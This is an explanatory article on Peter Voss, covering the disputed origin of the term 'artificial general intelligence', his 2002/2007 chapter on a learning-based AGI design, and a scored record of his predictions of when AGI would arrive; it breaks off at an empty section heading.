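# Peter Voss: the naming of "AGI" and his predictions of its arrival

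## Who Peter Voss is, and who named "artificial general intelligence"

Peter Voss is an engineer and entrepreneur who has been trying since 2001 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to learn and perform the range of cognitive tasks that people can. He says he coined the term with two other researchers, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. He has also predicted when AGI would arrive, and he believes that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot become AGI.

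Voss was born in Germany, moved to South Africa at twelve and started out in electronics. He told Camille Morhardt, host of Intel's podcast *InTechnology*, that he then fell in love with software, and that his company grew from a garage to 400 people and a stock-market listing. That growth took seven years, according to CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai*, and the product was an ERP package, software that a business uses to manage its accounts, stock and orders. He sold his interest in 1993, according to Singularity Weblog. Afterwards, it bothered him that software, including his own, had no common sense and could not learn. He spent five years studying intelligence, during which he computerized a South African test of cognitive ability designed to be free of cultural bias.

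On 10 December 2001, Voss announced a company that would develop and sell a "general intelligence software engine" (Voss 2001, *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*). The company became Adaptive A.I. Inc. In 2008 he founded Smart Action, which automates telephone calls, and used that business to fund a research company, AGI Innovations, as Emerj reported. He has run Aigo.ai since December 2017, according to The Org's *Peter Voss*. Aigo.ai sells call centers what he calls a chatbot with a brain, and the retailer 1-800-Flowers has been a customer. He says the pull of such commercial work is one reason AGI is late.

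Voss defines his goal by contrasting it with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a fixed set of tasks. His usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He told Morhardt that the intelligence it displayed belonged to its engineers, and that it could not have played checkers. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) argue that the whole field drifted toward narrow AI after 1955, when John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" for machines that would think and learn as people do.

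Voss's test for AGI is somewhat less strict than the usual one about physical abilities and stricter about learning. A machine can pass with poor senses and no dexterity if it thinks at human level. Voss calls this the "Helen Hawking" theory, after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking. A system fails if it cannot pick up new knowledge by itself as it goes along, even if it already performs a great many tasks. He favors a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind in which memory, learning, reasoning and action work together from the start.

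### The first use in print

"Coined" can mean putting the words in print first, proposing them to the group around Goertzel, choosing them for that group's book, or making them common. The evidence for these acts varies greatly in quality and does not all point to the same person.

None of the three men was the first to use the term in print. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, prepared a poster for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technology for building things molecule by molecule. In the abstract of *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he wrote that nanotechnology "and artificial general intelligence" had implications far beyond the Pentagon's plans for future war. In the full text, he raised the possibility that both technologies would arrive within the first few decades of the 21st century, and warned of an arms race too fast for anyone to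 stabilize.

Gubrud seems to have meant by the phrase roughly what people mean now. Perspectivist, a user of an internet forum, has quoted the paper as defining it as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire and reason with general knowledge. A forum post is a weak source for the exact wording, but the definition fits the rest of the paper's argument, in which such systems could run military production without people. Gubrud did not treat the phrase as a fixed label, and elsewhere in the paper he writes "advanced artificial intelligence" and "humanoid artificial intelligence" for what looks like the same thing.

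Goertzel has said that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after settling on the term himself, and nothing suggests that Voss or Legg knew of it in 2001. Goertzel has also joked that he is waiting for some Russian to turn up with a use from 1953. All three words were already in use, and "general intelligence" was an established expression in psychology, so two people could easily have combined them independently. The same may have happened within Goertzel's own circle, as discussed below.

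### Why the group wanted a new name

The proposal and choice of the term "artificial general intelligence", and much of its spread, go back to one book. Around 2001 or 2002, Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were collecting chapters from researchers who wanted to build machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel privately called this work "real AI", and the book's provisional title was *Real AI*.

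Goertzel came to think the title was too provocative. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he explained that narrow AI is real AI too, in its own sense. He was himself applying machine learning to genomics data and to detecting sentiment in chat messages, so the title would have implied that some of his own work wasn't real AI.

"Strong AI" was the obvious alternative, since the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used it for nearly the same idea. Goertzel gave two objections to it in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, a blog post of August 2011. First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and calling existing systems weak insults the people who built them. Deep Blue, he pointed out, is a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil avoided this problem by contrasting "strong" with "narrow", but the two are not opposites. Second, philosophers since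 John Searle had used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. A researcher can try to build a machine with general abilities without having a view on that thesis.

The contributors then discussed other adjectives by email, including "broad", "wide" and "general". Goertzel recalled this discussion in 2020, in the AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI*. Pei Wang, a researcher who had once worked for him, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order. The others thought the abbreviation GAI would be read as "gay" and would not work in the United States.

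"General" also appealed because of its use in psychology. Psychologists have long observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor behind this *g*, or general intelligence. It is what IQ tests aim to measure. According to Goertzel in 2020, Legg and Voss both reasoned that since psychology already had "GI", a machine version would be artificial GI. The connection is fairly loose, because the *g* factor describes how people differ from one another, while the "general" in AGI describes how many kinds of problem a single system can handle. But it tied the new term to an existing science, and Voss took it seriously. In his chapter for the book, he acknowledged that general intelligence was controversial and said he would take its existence as given.

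Goertzel never much liked the term, but it was the best suggestion he received. He complained that it lacked the pizzazz of a name like "artificial life", that "artificial" suggests a mere tool, that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea what intelligence is.

### Who proposed the phrase

Goertzel has told the story at least three times, and not always in the same way. In the 2011 post, his answer to whether he had invented the term was "not quite". He wrote that he had emailed friends for title ideas and that Shane Legg, a researcher who had previously worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence". He told Muehlhauser the same thing in 2013. By 2020 he was no longer sure. He thought either Legg or Voss had proposed the term, and added that maybe both of them believe they invented it.

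Voss gave his account on his blog in February 2017. *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a post by a fellow AGI developer, summarizes it as saying that Voss, Goertzel and Legg selected the term together. Voss and Jovanović likewise write that the three "coined" it in 2002 for the book's title. When Morhardt asked him how this had happened, Voss said they had tried different ideas and then the three of them had decided. He did not say who first suggested the words.

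Voss and Goertzel disagree less than it appears. Voss describes an agreement on a title, while Goertzel, in 2011 and 2013, describes the suggestion that led to one. Both accounts could be true, and Voss is being loose, not dishonest, when he uses "coined" for a joint decision.

Goertzel's earlier statements about who suggested the term deserve more weight than his later one. He made them closer to the event, they agree with each other, and in them he turned down credit that people kept offering him. By 2020 Voss had been giving his own version in public for three years. Goertzel's new doubt may reflect that more than any fresh recollection, although it could also be an honest correction. If recollections were the only evidence, the answer would be Legg, with moderate confidence.

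A document from 2001, however, favors Voss. In *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, dated 23 December 2001, Voss (2001) invited potential partners, employees and investors to a series of one-day events in California. He wrote that the workshops would introduce "my company's AGI model (artificial general intelligence)". No earlier dated use of the term by any of the three men has so far come to light. Voss spelled out the abbreviation, so he evidently did not expect his readers to know it. He applied the phrase to his own design and did not mention a book.

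The email discussion may already have taken place by Christmas 2001, and Voss may have taken the phrase from it for his new company. Goertzel's dates allow this. In 2011 he placed the discussion in "2002 or so", but in 2020 he said the book got under way around 2001 or 2002. He is also generally unreliable on dates. He puts his first meeting with Gubrud in 2010 in one account and at the 2009 conference in another.

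It is also plausible that Voss coined the phrase himself and that it reached the book through him, or that he and Legg coined it separately. Thirteen days before the workshop notice, Voss was already writing about a "general intelligence" engine, which lacked only the word "artificial".

The first reading seems only slightly more likely, because it requires only that Goertzel misremembered a year, while the second requires that he named the wrong man twice or knew only part of what happened. Legg has the best-documented claim to having proposed the phrase for the book, and Voss is the first person in the group documented as using it. The emails would settle the question.

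### From subtitle to title

The workshop notice does settle a smaller dispute about when the term was coined. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* gives the year as 2001, while Voss and Jovanović give 2002. The notice shows that Voss was using the phrase in public before the end of 2001, so the group cannot have first had it in 2002. At most, 2002 is the year they adopted it for the book.

Even that adoption was slower than either man remembers. Goertzel had taken up the term by 20 May 2002, when *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002) listed questions for comparing approaches to "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". But the book still had its old name. When Voss put his chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), online on 22 August, the note at its head gave the title of the forthcoming volume as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.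 *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the same title for the book and names Goertzel and Pennachin as its editors. Yudkowsky was still using that title on 7 November 2002, when someone on a mailing list asked him about the work.

So the phrase first entered the book in the subtitle, beneath "Real AI", the name it was supposed to replace. Goertzel describes the change as a single step in which he decided "Real AI" was too edgy, asked for something better, and used what Legg sent him. There were probably two steps. The editors had added the phrase to the subtitle by August 2002, and they dropped "Real AI" later, probably after early November, unless Yudkowsky was repeating an outdated title.

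These documents show that by the summer of 2002 several contributors were using the phrase and it was in the book's working title. They don't establish who coined it, because a subtitle doesn't record who thought of it, and both chapters are later than Voss's workshop notice.

Goertzel writes that he and Pennachin used the term for the title of the book they edited, and an edited book's title is for its editors to decide. Voss's list of three people omits both Pennachin and Pei Wang. According to Goertzel, Wang argued for a different word order in the same discussion. Most likely, about half a dozen people discussed the name, with Voss and Legg prominent among them, and the decision was then formally Goertzel and Pennachin's.

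Springer released the book in hardcover on 30 November 2006 and electronically on 17 January 2007, with 2007 as the copyright year. Goertzel and Voss have both since said, wrongly, that it came out in 2005, though Voss and Jovanović cite it as a 2007 publication. Voss's chapter went online about four years before it appeared in print, so "Voss's 2007 chapter" may not reflect what he thought in 2007.

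### How the term spread

Goertzel claims credit for this part, and the record mostly supports him. He has said openly that he wanted to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, and to encourage other people to do ambitious AI research. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI was a good route to it. Klein found investors hard to win over and concluded that AGI first needed a higher profile.

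The two organized a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Entry was free, and they paid the costs from their own limited funds, with Klein paying the larger share. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he learned at the event how many AI researchers had ambitions of this kind but kept quiet because they feared for their reputations. A full conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008 and became annual. Goertzel also co-wrote an article on AGI for *AI Magazine*, the field's mainstream periodical, with co-authors from companies such as IBM.

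Goertzel probably helped the name stick by keeping the conferences open to every method. Earlier discussions of "human-level AI" had, in his view, tended to tie the goal to a particular method. Now a logician and a neural-network researcher could both say they worked on AGI without conceding anything to each other. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts that by 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky were calling it "the emerging term of art". Goertzel admits that nobody can measure how much his efforts contributed, since nobody knows how the field would have developed without them.

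Voss played a smaller part in spreading the term, but an early one. He was using it with investors and recruits before Goertzel had the idea for his first workshop. In December 2002, *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) advertised for people to design and run training tasks for his "AGI system", with pay mostly in equity and satisfaction. He later used "AGI" in a company name. Voss was hiring people to build a system based on his own theory of how to reach AGI, while Goertzel was building a community that would discuss AGI under any theory.

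## Voss's 2007 chapter and its argument for building AGI directly

Voss set out his theory in "Essentials of General Intelligence", which he put online in August 2002 and Springer printed in Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). In it he argues for a way to reach AGI and describes a program his company was then writing. He left out some of the algorithms because the company owned them, so nobody could rebuild the program from the text.

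Voss defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. His case for a direct path to a machine with that ability rests on four claims:

1. An ability to learn that is not tied to any one domain exists.
2. A limited number of functions, closely integrated, is enough to produce it.
3. Language, logic and abstract thought are elaborations of those functions.
4. Existing hardware and software are adequate, given the right design.

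He concludes that researchers should first build a small prototype with roughly the cognition of an animal. He calls work on robotics, language or formal logic at this stage "a costly sideshow". He accepts that ordinary, domain-specific research would eventually reach AGI, but expects that route to be long and inefficient. He has kept to this view, and *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) again offers "a more direct path", now with more emphasis on how a system forms concepts.

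### How well the four claims hold up

Voss cites only an article on the *g* factor for the existence of general intelligence, and this cannot show that a single mechanism does the learning. His better evidence is the range of things people learn. Some researchers who built robots and simulated creatures held that intelligence is always fitted to a particular niche. Voss replies that people cope with problems far outside anything one could call their niche.

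Voss's editors, Goertzel and Pennachin, raise a harder objection. They call a system fully generally intelligent for complexity *N* if it can achieve any goal of complexity *N* in any environment of complexity *N*. They argue that people manage this only when *N* is small. For harder problems, the brain relies on specialized abilities, such as those for vision and social life, and people do badly at equally complex problems that these abilities don't fit, such as proving randomly generated theorems. If so, a general learner exists but is rather weak, and the hard part of building AGI is combining it with many specialized abilities.

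Voss has a partial reply. He concedes that generality has a "hefty efficiency price", and that Deep Blue would not have beaten a world champion if IBM had also designed it to direct air traffic and diagnose disease. He expects a general system to learn specialized skills as it needs them. But if evolution built some of our specialized skills into the brain, a machine that starts without them may learn much more slowly than a child.

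Voss thinks five functions are enough. A system must remember and recognize patterns, relate them to each other, learn and perform actions, use feedback from a goal system, and adjust its own settings. He gives reasons why each is necessary but assumes that together they are sufficient.

In *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2012), Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues deny that any such list could be sufficient. They argue that every practical learning algorithm can find only the kinds of regularity that its way of representing the world can express, and that a system assembled from such algorithms inherits their limits. They compare cognitive architectures to the automata that came before computers, each built to carry out a single procedure.

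Taken literally, this is too strong, because a combination can do what none of its parts can. A single logic gate cannot run arbitrary programs, but a computer built from enough gates and memory can. Still, Voss would have to show that his combination gains such an ability, and he doesn't. His text is ten years older than the objection, and because he withheld the algorithms, readers can't work out what the system could represent.

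Voss calls it "controversial" to treat language, logic and abstract thought as elaborations of the same functions. In support, he argues from genetics, the evolutionary timetable and developmental psychology that humans differ only modestly from higher animals. However, a small genetic change can have large effects. And if evolution took the last step quickly, that shows the step was short from an ape's brain, but it may be much longer from a program that scans a simulated world. Voss promises to elaborate later in the chapter, but he mostly provides a list of ten future developments, including "structured language acquisition" and "deduction, achieved through selective concept activation", without explaining how the system would achieve them.

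This claim matters most because the decision to begin with animal-level cognition depends on it. If language needs something that pattern matching and association lack, the prototype could pass every test and still provide no path to language. Language models, which start from text, have since made Voss's order of development look less natural.

Voss writes that current hardware and software technology is adequate for "practical AGI systems", but that scaling up to human-level storage and processing will take "very substantial resources". These statements are compatible if he means that AGI needs more computers but no new kind of computer. His prototype could not show this, since he kept it at low resolution and considered scaling only in theory. Goertzel and Pennachin were more cautious, and thought that computers were only just becoming powerful enough for advanced AGI software.

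The software half is weaker still, and the trouble comes from Voss's own text. He names five crucial areas that he considers "sadly under-researched":

- incremental learning, in which a system adds new knowledge as it arrives without retraining as a whole
- support for patterns that unfold in time
- networks that change their own structure
- systems that tune their own parameters
- senses that adapt which features they extract

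These are most of the parts of his design. He might answer that his company was doing the missing research, but that would mean existing software was not adequate when he wrote.

### How the design works

The system takes in information through probes, which are software senses. A probe can take in images, sound or raw data such as keyboard input, and it reduces this input to a list of values for features such as color, size and shape. The system can point a probe at one part of a scene and raise or lower its resolution. Voss considers this essential because any realistic environment contains far more detail than a system can process. He argues that when people select the data beforehand, they supply part of the intelligence.

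The feature lists go into a single network of nodes and links, which stores all of the system's knowledge and skills. The network reorganizes itself, becoming denser where the data or the system's goals require finer distinctions. Voss took this idea from an existing method, Growing Neural Gas.

Recognition works by fuzzy matching. Each stored pattern has a tolerance, and a new input matches if it falls within that tolerance. To use invented numbers, if a stored object has a brightness of 60 and a tolerance of 10, an object with a brightness of 64 matches, and the system merges it into the stored pattern, a process Voss calls "nudging". An object with a brightness of 90 needs its own pattern. The system deletes patterns that turn out to be unimportant. Real patterns have many features, and in one mode of matching the stored patterns compete until only one remains. The system can therefore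 learn from one example at a time. Voss contrasts this with back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which he regards as powerful but poorly suited to incremental learning.

Links connect patterns that occurred together, in sequence or near each other in space. When the system recognizes one pattern, activation spreads along these links and makes related patterns easier to recognize. After recognizing a desk, for example, the system would be more likely to match a blurred shape on it to a cup than to a bird. This lingering activation and current perception together form the system's short-term memory.

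The system also learns to act. Its actions can move something in the world, redirect a probe or change an internal setting. A designer can specify an action beforehand, a trainer can teach it, or the system can discover it through random exploration. Reinforcement then strengthens or weakens the links between situations and actions, depending on the feedback.

Finally, a special probe monitors the system itself and adjusts its parameters, such as how much noise to tolerate, how fast to learn and how much to explore. Poor settings could undermine the rest of the system, which would confuse different things if its tolerance were too wide and treat every variation as new if it were too narrow.

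Voss acknowledges that few of these parts were original and says his "key innovation" was selecting and integrating established technologies. In their introduction to the book, Goertzel and Pennachin describe the plan as building ever more complex virtual primates. They add that the first one perceived and acted on the Windows environment, so its body was little like an ape's.

### Seed AI

Voss intends the design to be a Seed AI, a system that starts with a small set of basic abilities, learns the rest, and eventually improves its own design. In the first of two phases, programmers code the basic abilities and the system uses them to acquire a large amount of knowledge. In the second, it understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately.

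Only the first phase has much to do with what Voss was building. A program that adjusts its own noise tolerance is tuning a setting its designers provided. To redesign itself, it would have to understand software engineering, which requires the abstract thought that Voss had put off. His economic argument is stronger. If a system can learn its skills, programmers have to solve the problem of learning only once, instead of writing a new system for every application.

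### The security monitor test

Voss proposed three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds. The clearest is the "Adaptive Security Monitor", which watches video and alarm panels in a place such as a factory or office building. It has to sort what it sees into three states:

| State | Meaning | How the system learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Normal | By scanning the environment |
| Yellow | Minor or known disturbance | From samples, some at high resolution |
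| Red | Major or unknown disturbance | No samples; everything else counts as red |

The system first scans the scene at different levels of detail until it has learned what normal looks like. A trainer then shows it examples of yellow conditions. In operation, it scans continuously at low resolution. It must have learned to look more closely when something doesn't fit, because the difference between yellow and red may show only at higher resolution. It must also adapt to a changed or entirely different environment through exposure alone.

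The system can't learn the red state from examples, so it has to detect when an input matches neither the normal scene nor any known disturbance. This depends heavily on tolerance. If the tolerance is too wide, the system mistakes a new kind of break-in for a familiar disturbance, and if it is too narrow, a shadow sets off the alarm. Because the system learns by exposure, it could also come to treat a slowly developing fault as normal. Voss does not explain how it would distinguish such a fault from a harmless change.

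Success would show that the program can learn without labels for most of what it sees, direct its own attention and detect novelty. By itself, it would be weak evidence of generality, since a narrow system can do the same job. Voss mentions a similar site-monitoring application at MIT. He admits that others had accomplished all his test tasks many times before, but writes that the point "is not what is being done, but how it is done".

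Showing generality would therefore require running the same program, unchanged, on all three tests. In the "Sight Assistant", a trainer uses voice commands to steer a movable eye, and the system must learn to name at least a hundred objects. In the "Maze Explorer", the system controls a figure that must find hidden rewards while avoiding obstacles, some of which move. A program that learned all three without task-specific programming would be more general than most AI systems of the time.

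Even that result would need careful checking, because designers could build knowledge of a task into the choice of features that a probe extracts, or into the script that configures the system's actions, and still truthfully say that they had not reprogrammed the engine. The tests also don't require learning in one world to help in another. Success would not show that the approach scales to human-level problems or leads to language.

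Voss set no pass mark beyond the hundred objects, and his company designed both the system and the tests. Researchers later built shared environments that partly address this problem, such as RAIR Lab's *PAGI World*, a two-dimensional simulation in which different groups can test competing systems on the same tasks.

### What Voss reported, and what changed by 2007

The chapter gives one performance figure. On a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, the program could process several complex patterns per second against a store of hundreds of thousands of features, before anyone had tuned it for speed. This shows that a prototype could run on cheap hardware, but not that it recognized the patterns correctly or learned anything from them. Voss gives no results for the three tests, no error rates or learning times, and no comparison with another program.

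In 2002, Voss had given a higher figure of "well over a million" stored features on the same kind of PC. He doesn't explain the reduction. It may be a correction, or the program may have started doing more work on each feature.

In the 2002 version, testing the integrated system was a milestone for the project. In Goertzel and Pennachin's book, Voss says that the company had reached it by starting such tests, which fits his December 2002 advertisement for people to work on them. He also added control states modeled on emotions, such as curiosity and boredom, and dropped a sentence about spreading the program over several machines.

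The argument and the proposed tests stayed the same, so the chapter is best read as a lightly updated statement of his 2002 views. Even the later version describes unfinished work, because the company didn't complete its first-generation engine until 2008, according to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss now calls the 2002 publication an "outline" of an AGI architecture, which is a fair description.

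### Novamente, Cyc and the missing researchers

Voss and Shane Legg co-wrote the section on other people's research. The 2002 version credits Legg in a footnote, and the printed version adds that he was "then at Adaptive A.I., Inc". Legg had therefore worked for Voss as well as for Goertzel, and had apparently left before the book came out. Neither version credits him with any other part of the chapter, including the design and the main argument.

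Voss and Legg considered Goertzel's Novamente probably the closest project to theirs, since it also aimed at general intelligence. It combined explicit logical representations with a spreading-activation network much like Voss's. Voss and Legg objected to the logical representations. If a designer writes in the high-level concepts and the rules for reasoning about them, those concepts may have no connection to anything the system has experienced. This is called the symbol grounding problem. Voss and Legg claimed that their own design avoided it because all its knowledge came from interaction with an environment.

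Goertzel and Pennachin have a good answer, which is that where a system's knowledge comes from matters more than whether it uses logic, and that a logical system can form its propositions from experience. They intended Novamente to learn this way, for example by talking with people about shapes on a shared drawing panel. But their answer was also largely a plan. They had implemented only about a quarter of the design, and its commercial applications ran on special-purpose control procedures. By their own account, this kept it far below its potential. Neither side had a working general system that could settle the question.

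The criticism of Cyc has held up better. Douglas Lenat's project employed trained staff to enter common-sense knowledge into a huge database in logical form. Voss and Legg doubted that this would produce much general intelligence, because Cyc could not acquire knowledge by itself. They also asked whether facts about cats and dogs could mean anything to a computer that had never encountered an animal.

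Their statement that Cyc "claims to pursue" general intelligence is less well supported. According to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), Cyc makes no such claim. Goertzel and Pennachin say that it began as an attempt at true AI but soon moved away from that goal. This weakens the complaint that Cyc had failed at general intelligence, but not the point about learning.

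Voss then asks why so few people were taking the direct path if it is so promising. His "short answer" is that 80% of people working in AI don't believe in general intelligence. Of those who do, 80% think human-level AI is impossible or a very long way off. Of the remainder, 80% work on narrow projects for commercial or academic reasons, and of those still left, 80% have "a poor conceptual framework". That leaves 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016 of the field, or about one researcher in 625.

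Voss calls this a caricature with "more than a grain of truth" and offers no survey to support it. He was right that few people worked on AGI. Even in 2016, *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* found that only a small number of architectures explicitly pursued it. But a shortage of researchers doesn't show that building AGI directly is a good approach. Some of the people he counts as lost may have correctly judged the problem too hard for the methods of the time.

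He also warned that the few projects with a sound approach could lose focus, sometimes because "commercial considerations hijack a project's direction". He later said much the same about his own company.

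## What Voss predicted, and when each prediction fell due

By 2005 Voss was publicly predicting when AGI would arrive. Scoring his predictions fairly requires recording what he said would exist, by when and on what condition, and separating his forecasts from his company's goals. A company sets goals partly to motivate staff and investors, so a missed goal is weaker evidence of bad judgment than a missed forecast.

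An unconditional prediction fails if its date passes and the event hasn't happened. A conditional prediction applies only if a stated condition is met, such as enough funding, and otherwise neither succeeds nor fails. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, treat conditional predictions as valid because they still narrow down what to expect. They call one kind a "plan", a claim that anyone who takes certain steps will reach a certain result.

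In the table, "missed" means the date has passed and nothing excuses the failure. "Condition unmet" would mean the date has passed but the condition never held. "Open" means the date is still ahead. The standard for success is Voss's own test, which requires a machine that can learn and carry out a new task as easily as a person. He described it in Boom Room's video interview *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, from about spring 2026. A looser definition would not change any of the misses into successes, since no machine of 2017 could do the range of things people can.

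| When he said it | Prediction | Kind | Condition | Due | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | AGI in three to six years | Company projection | None | December 2008 to December 2011 | Missed |
| December 2005 | AGI in less than ten years | Forecast | None | December 2015 | Missed |
| September 2007 | AGI "quite likely" in less than five years | Forecast | None | September 2012 | Missed |
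| September 2007 | AGI "almost certainly" in less than ten years | Forecast | None | September 2017 | Missed |
| Early 2020s | Human-level AI in less than ten years | Forecast | "Enough effort" | Early 2030s | Open |
| 2024 | AGI possibly in less than five years | Forecast | A shift away from language models | 2029 | Open |
| About the turn of 2025–26 | Adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months | Company goal | About 50 more staff | Mid-2027 to about the start of 2028 | Open |
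| About spring 2026 | College-graduate level in about 18 months | Company goal | More funding | About autumn 2027 | Open |

The last two dates assume that the staff and the money arrived at once. Any delay pushes them back.

### The forecasts of 2005 and 2007

On 10 December 2005, Voss gave a lecture in Melbourne Beach, Florida, at a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons". In the published version, Voss (2006) wrote that "the pieces of the puzzle are out there now" and that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. He was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six. He admitted that this was a strong statement, but he attached no condition to either figure.

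The company did finish its first engine in 2008, just as its window opened, but Voss doesn't count that technology as AGI. He told Boom Room that it was a sort of "proto-AGI" that could think and learn like a human "to some limited extent". The lecture had set a much higher bar. There, Voss (2006) again required an ability to learn any kind of task, and he expected the result to be substantially better than people at reasoning and solving problems. Both predictions therefore count as missed. (The journal's editor went further and wrote that Voss envisioned humans progressing to "a more benevolent existence" within three to six years. Voss's own text doesn't promise that, so it isn't in the table.)

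Voss also predicted that a seed AI, once ready to learn, would take months to improve itself beyond recognition. He expected this "firm take-off" because there are practical limits on how fast anyone can build new hardware and redesign systems. Some people thought the process would finish within 24 hours, and others expected it to take decades. Nobody can test the prediction until AGI arrives, but combined with his main forecast, it implied machines well beyond human ability by about the end of 2016.

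In 2005 he expected the take-off to happen too fast for the legal system or society to adapt. In 2026 he told Boom Room that AGI would take a long time to spread everywhere, because professions and unions would resist it. Both predictions could be right, because a machine can improve faster than people adopt it. But anyone who heard the 2005 lecture would have expected a much more abrupt change than he now describes.

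Voss was just as confident at the Singularity Summit, a conference on smarter-than-human AI in San Francisco in September 2007. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) quotes his forecast that people would "almost certainly" develop AIs within ten years, and "quite likely" in under five. He evidently meant general AI, since narrow AI already existed, and he again attached no condition to the forecast.

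The 2017 miss is more damaging than the 2012 one because Voss used the stronger phrase, "almost certainly", for 2017. Someone who uses that phrase carefully should be wrong perhaps one time in twenty. "Quite likely" leaves a fair chance of being wrong, so the 2012 miss would prove little by itself.

The summit came 21 months after the lecture, and Voss's outer deadline moved by the same amount, from December 2015 to September 2017. This isn't strictly a postponement, because "less than ten years" only sets an upper limit, and someone who privately expected AGI in 2011 could have said it both times. The nearer dates also slipped, though less clearly. The company's window closed in December 2011, while the "quite likely" forecast ran to September 2012.

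### Two interviews that give nothing to score

In an undated interview for Emerj, Voss discussed when near-human AGI would have viable uses in the market. Faggella writes in *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that 18 months and three years both came up, but that no time-frame seemed conclusive. Voss was still funding his research from his telephone business, so the interview almost certainly took place before he started running Aigo.ai in December 2017. If so, both periods had run out by the end of 2020. But he doesn't seem to have committed to either, so it would be unfair to count them as misses.

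The other interview dates from April 2014. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, lists Voss's "[revised] optimism" and his timeline for AGI among the topics they covered, but gives no number. A revision was due by then, because the company's projection and the "quite likely" forecast from the summit had both expired, and the ten-year limit from the Florida lecture had only 20 months left.

### From "will" to "could, if"

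Sometime between 2007 and the early 2020s, Voss began attaching conditions to his dates. When Grill, in *The Path to General Artificial Intelligence*, asked him whether general AI was five years away or fifty, Voss replied that he usually answers in terms of money or effort instead of time. He said that nobody will ever get AGI if nobody works on it, but that human-level intelligence could come in less than ten years "if enough effort was put into it". The podcast is undated, but he mentions working on AGI for more than 20 years, so it probably dates from the early 2020s.

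Voss doesn't quantify "enough effort." If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, he can say that the effort fell short, and nobody could show otherwise from his wording. As Armstrong and Sotala explain, a caveat makes a prediction more likely to be true but less informative, because it rules out fewer futures.

The 2024 forecast is only slightly firmer. The show notes to The Troubadour Podcast's *Exploring the Future of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss* give his company's goal as reaching AGI within five years. In the recording, Voss is less definite. He believes AGI will come soon and says it "could be less than five years", whether through his company or another one. He ties this to researchers turning away from large language models toward systems closer to the human mind. He says money is his own company's only real constraint. With 12 people the work would "take forever",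 he says, and he wants to hire another 50.

In *The Secret is Out*, a post from around the turn of 2025–26, Voss writes that he has identified tasks for about 50 additional people, who would allow the company to reach its goal within 18 to 24 months. (The post is undated, but it describes a project launched "just over a year ago", after a change of direction in late 2024.) The goal is a system that runs on a single off-the-shelf computer and can learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker could learn, with no more help, time or training material than the worker would need.

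This is the best-formed prediction Voss has made, because outsiders could observe whether the condition was met and test the result. It fits Armstrong and Sotala's definition of a plan. But he doesn't say whether the predicted period starts with the first new employee or the fiftieth, and it takes time to find 50 people and train them to work on an unusual design.

Voss leaves open how long the work would take without new money, but his figures allow a crude estimate. Sixty-two people working for 18 to 24 months would put in 93 to 124 years of labor. Twelve people would need about eight to ten years to do the same amount, which would put AGI somewhere around 2034 to 2036. This assumes that the work divides evenly and that the present team has all the necessary skills. Still, it gives some content to "forever", and the date is much later than the one in the roadmap.

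In the Boom Room interview a few months later, Voss said that the company could reach the level of a college graduate in science and mathematics in about 18 months, "pending some additional funding". He was still looking for an investor, so that condition had not yet been met. He also said that AGI should be able, for example, to learn call-center work as a new employee does, by reading the manuals and listening to some calls, and to learn to drive in about 30 hours. If the funding comes, it should be fairly easy to tell whether he was right.

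In the same interview, he said that people could have built AGI 20 years ago, given a lot of money and effort. But when he gave his dates in the 2005 lecture, he didn't mention needing more money, and he cited his own company's work and its projections. He can't make the predictions conditional on money after their deadline has passed, so they remain missed, whether or not a lack of money was the cause.

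In 2005, Voss's outer limit for the arrival of AGI was ten years, and it was ten years again in the early 2020s. It fell to perhaps five years in 2024 and to about 18 months in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because he counted from the day of his lecture in 2005 but from the arrival of funding in 2026. The 2026 estimate can therefore stay at 18 months for as long as the funding doesn't arrive.

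### How his dates compare with other people's

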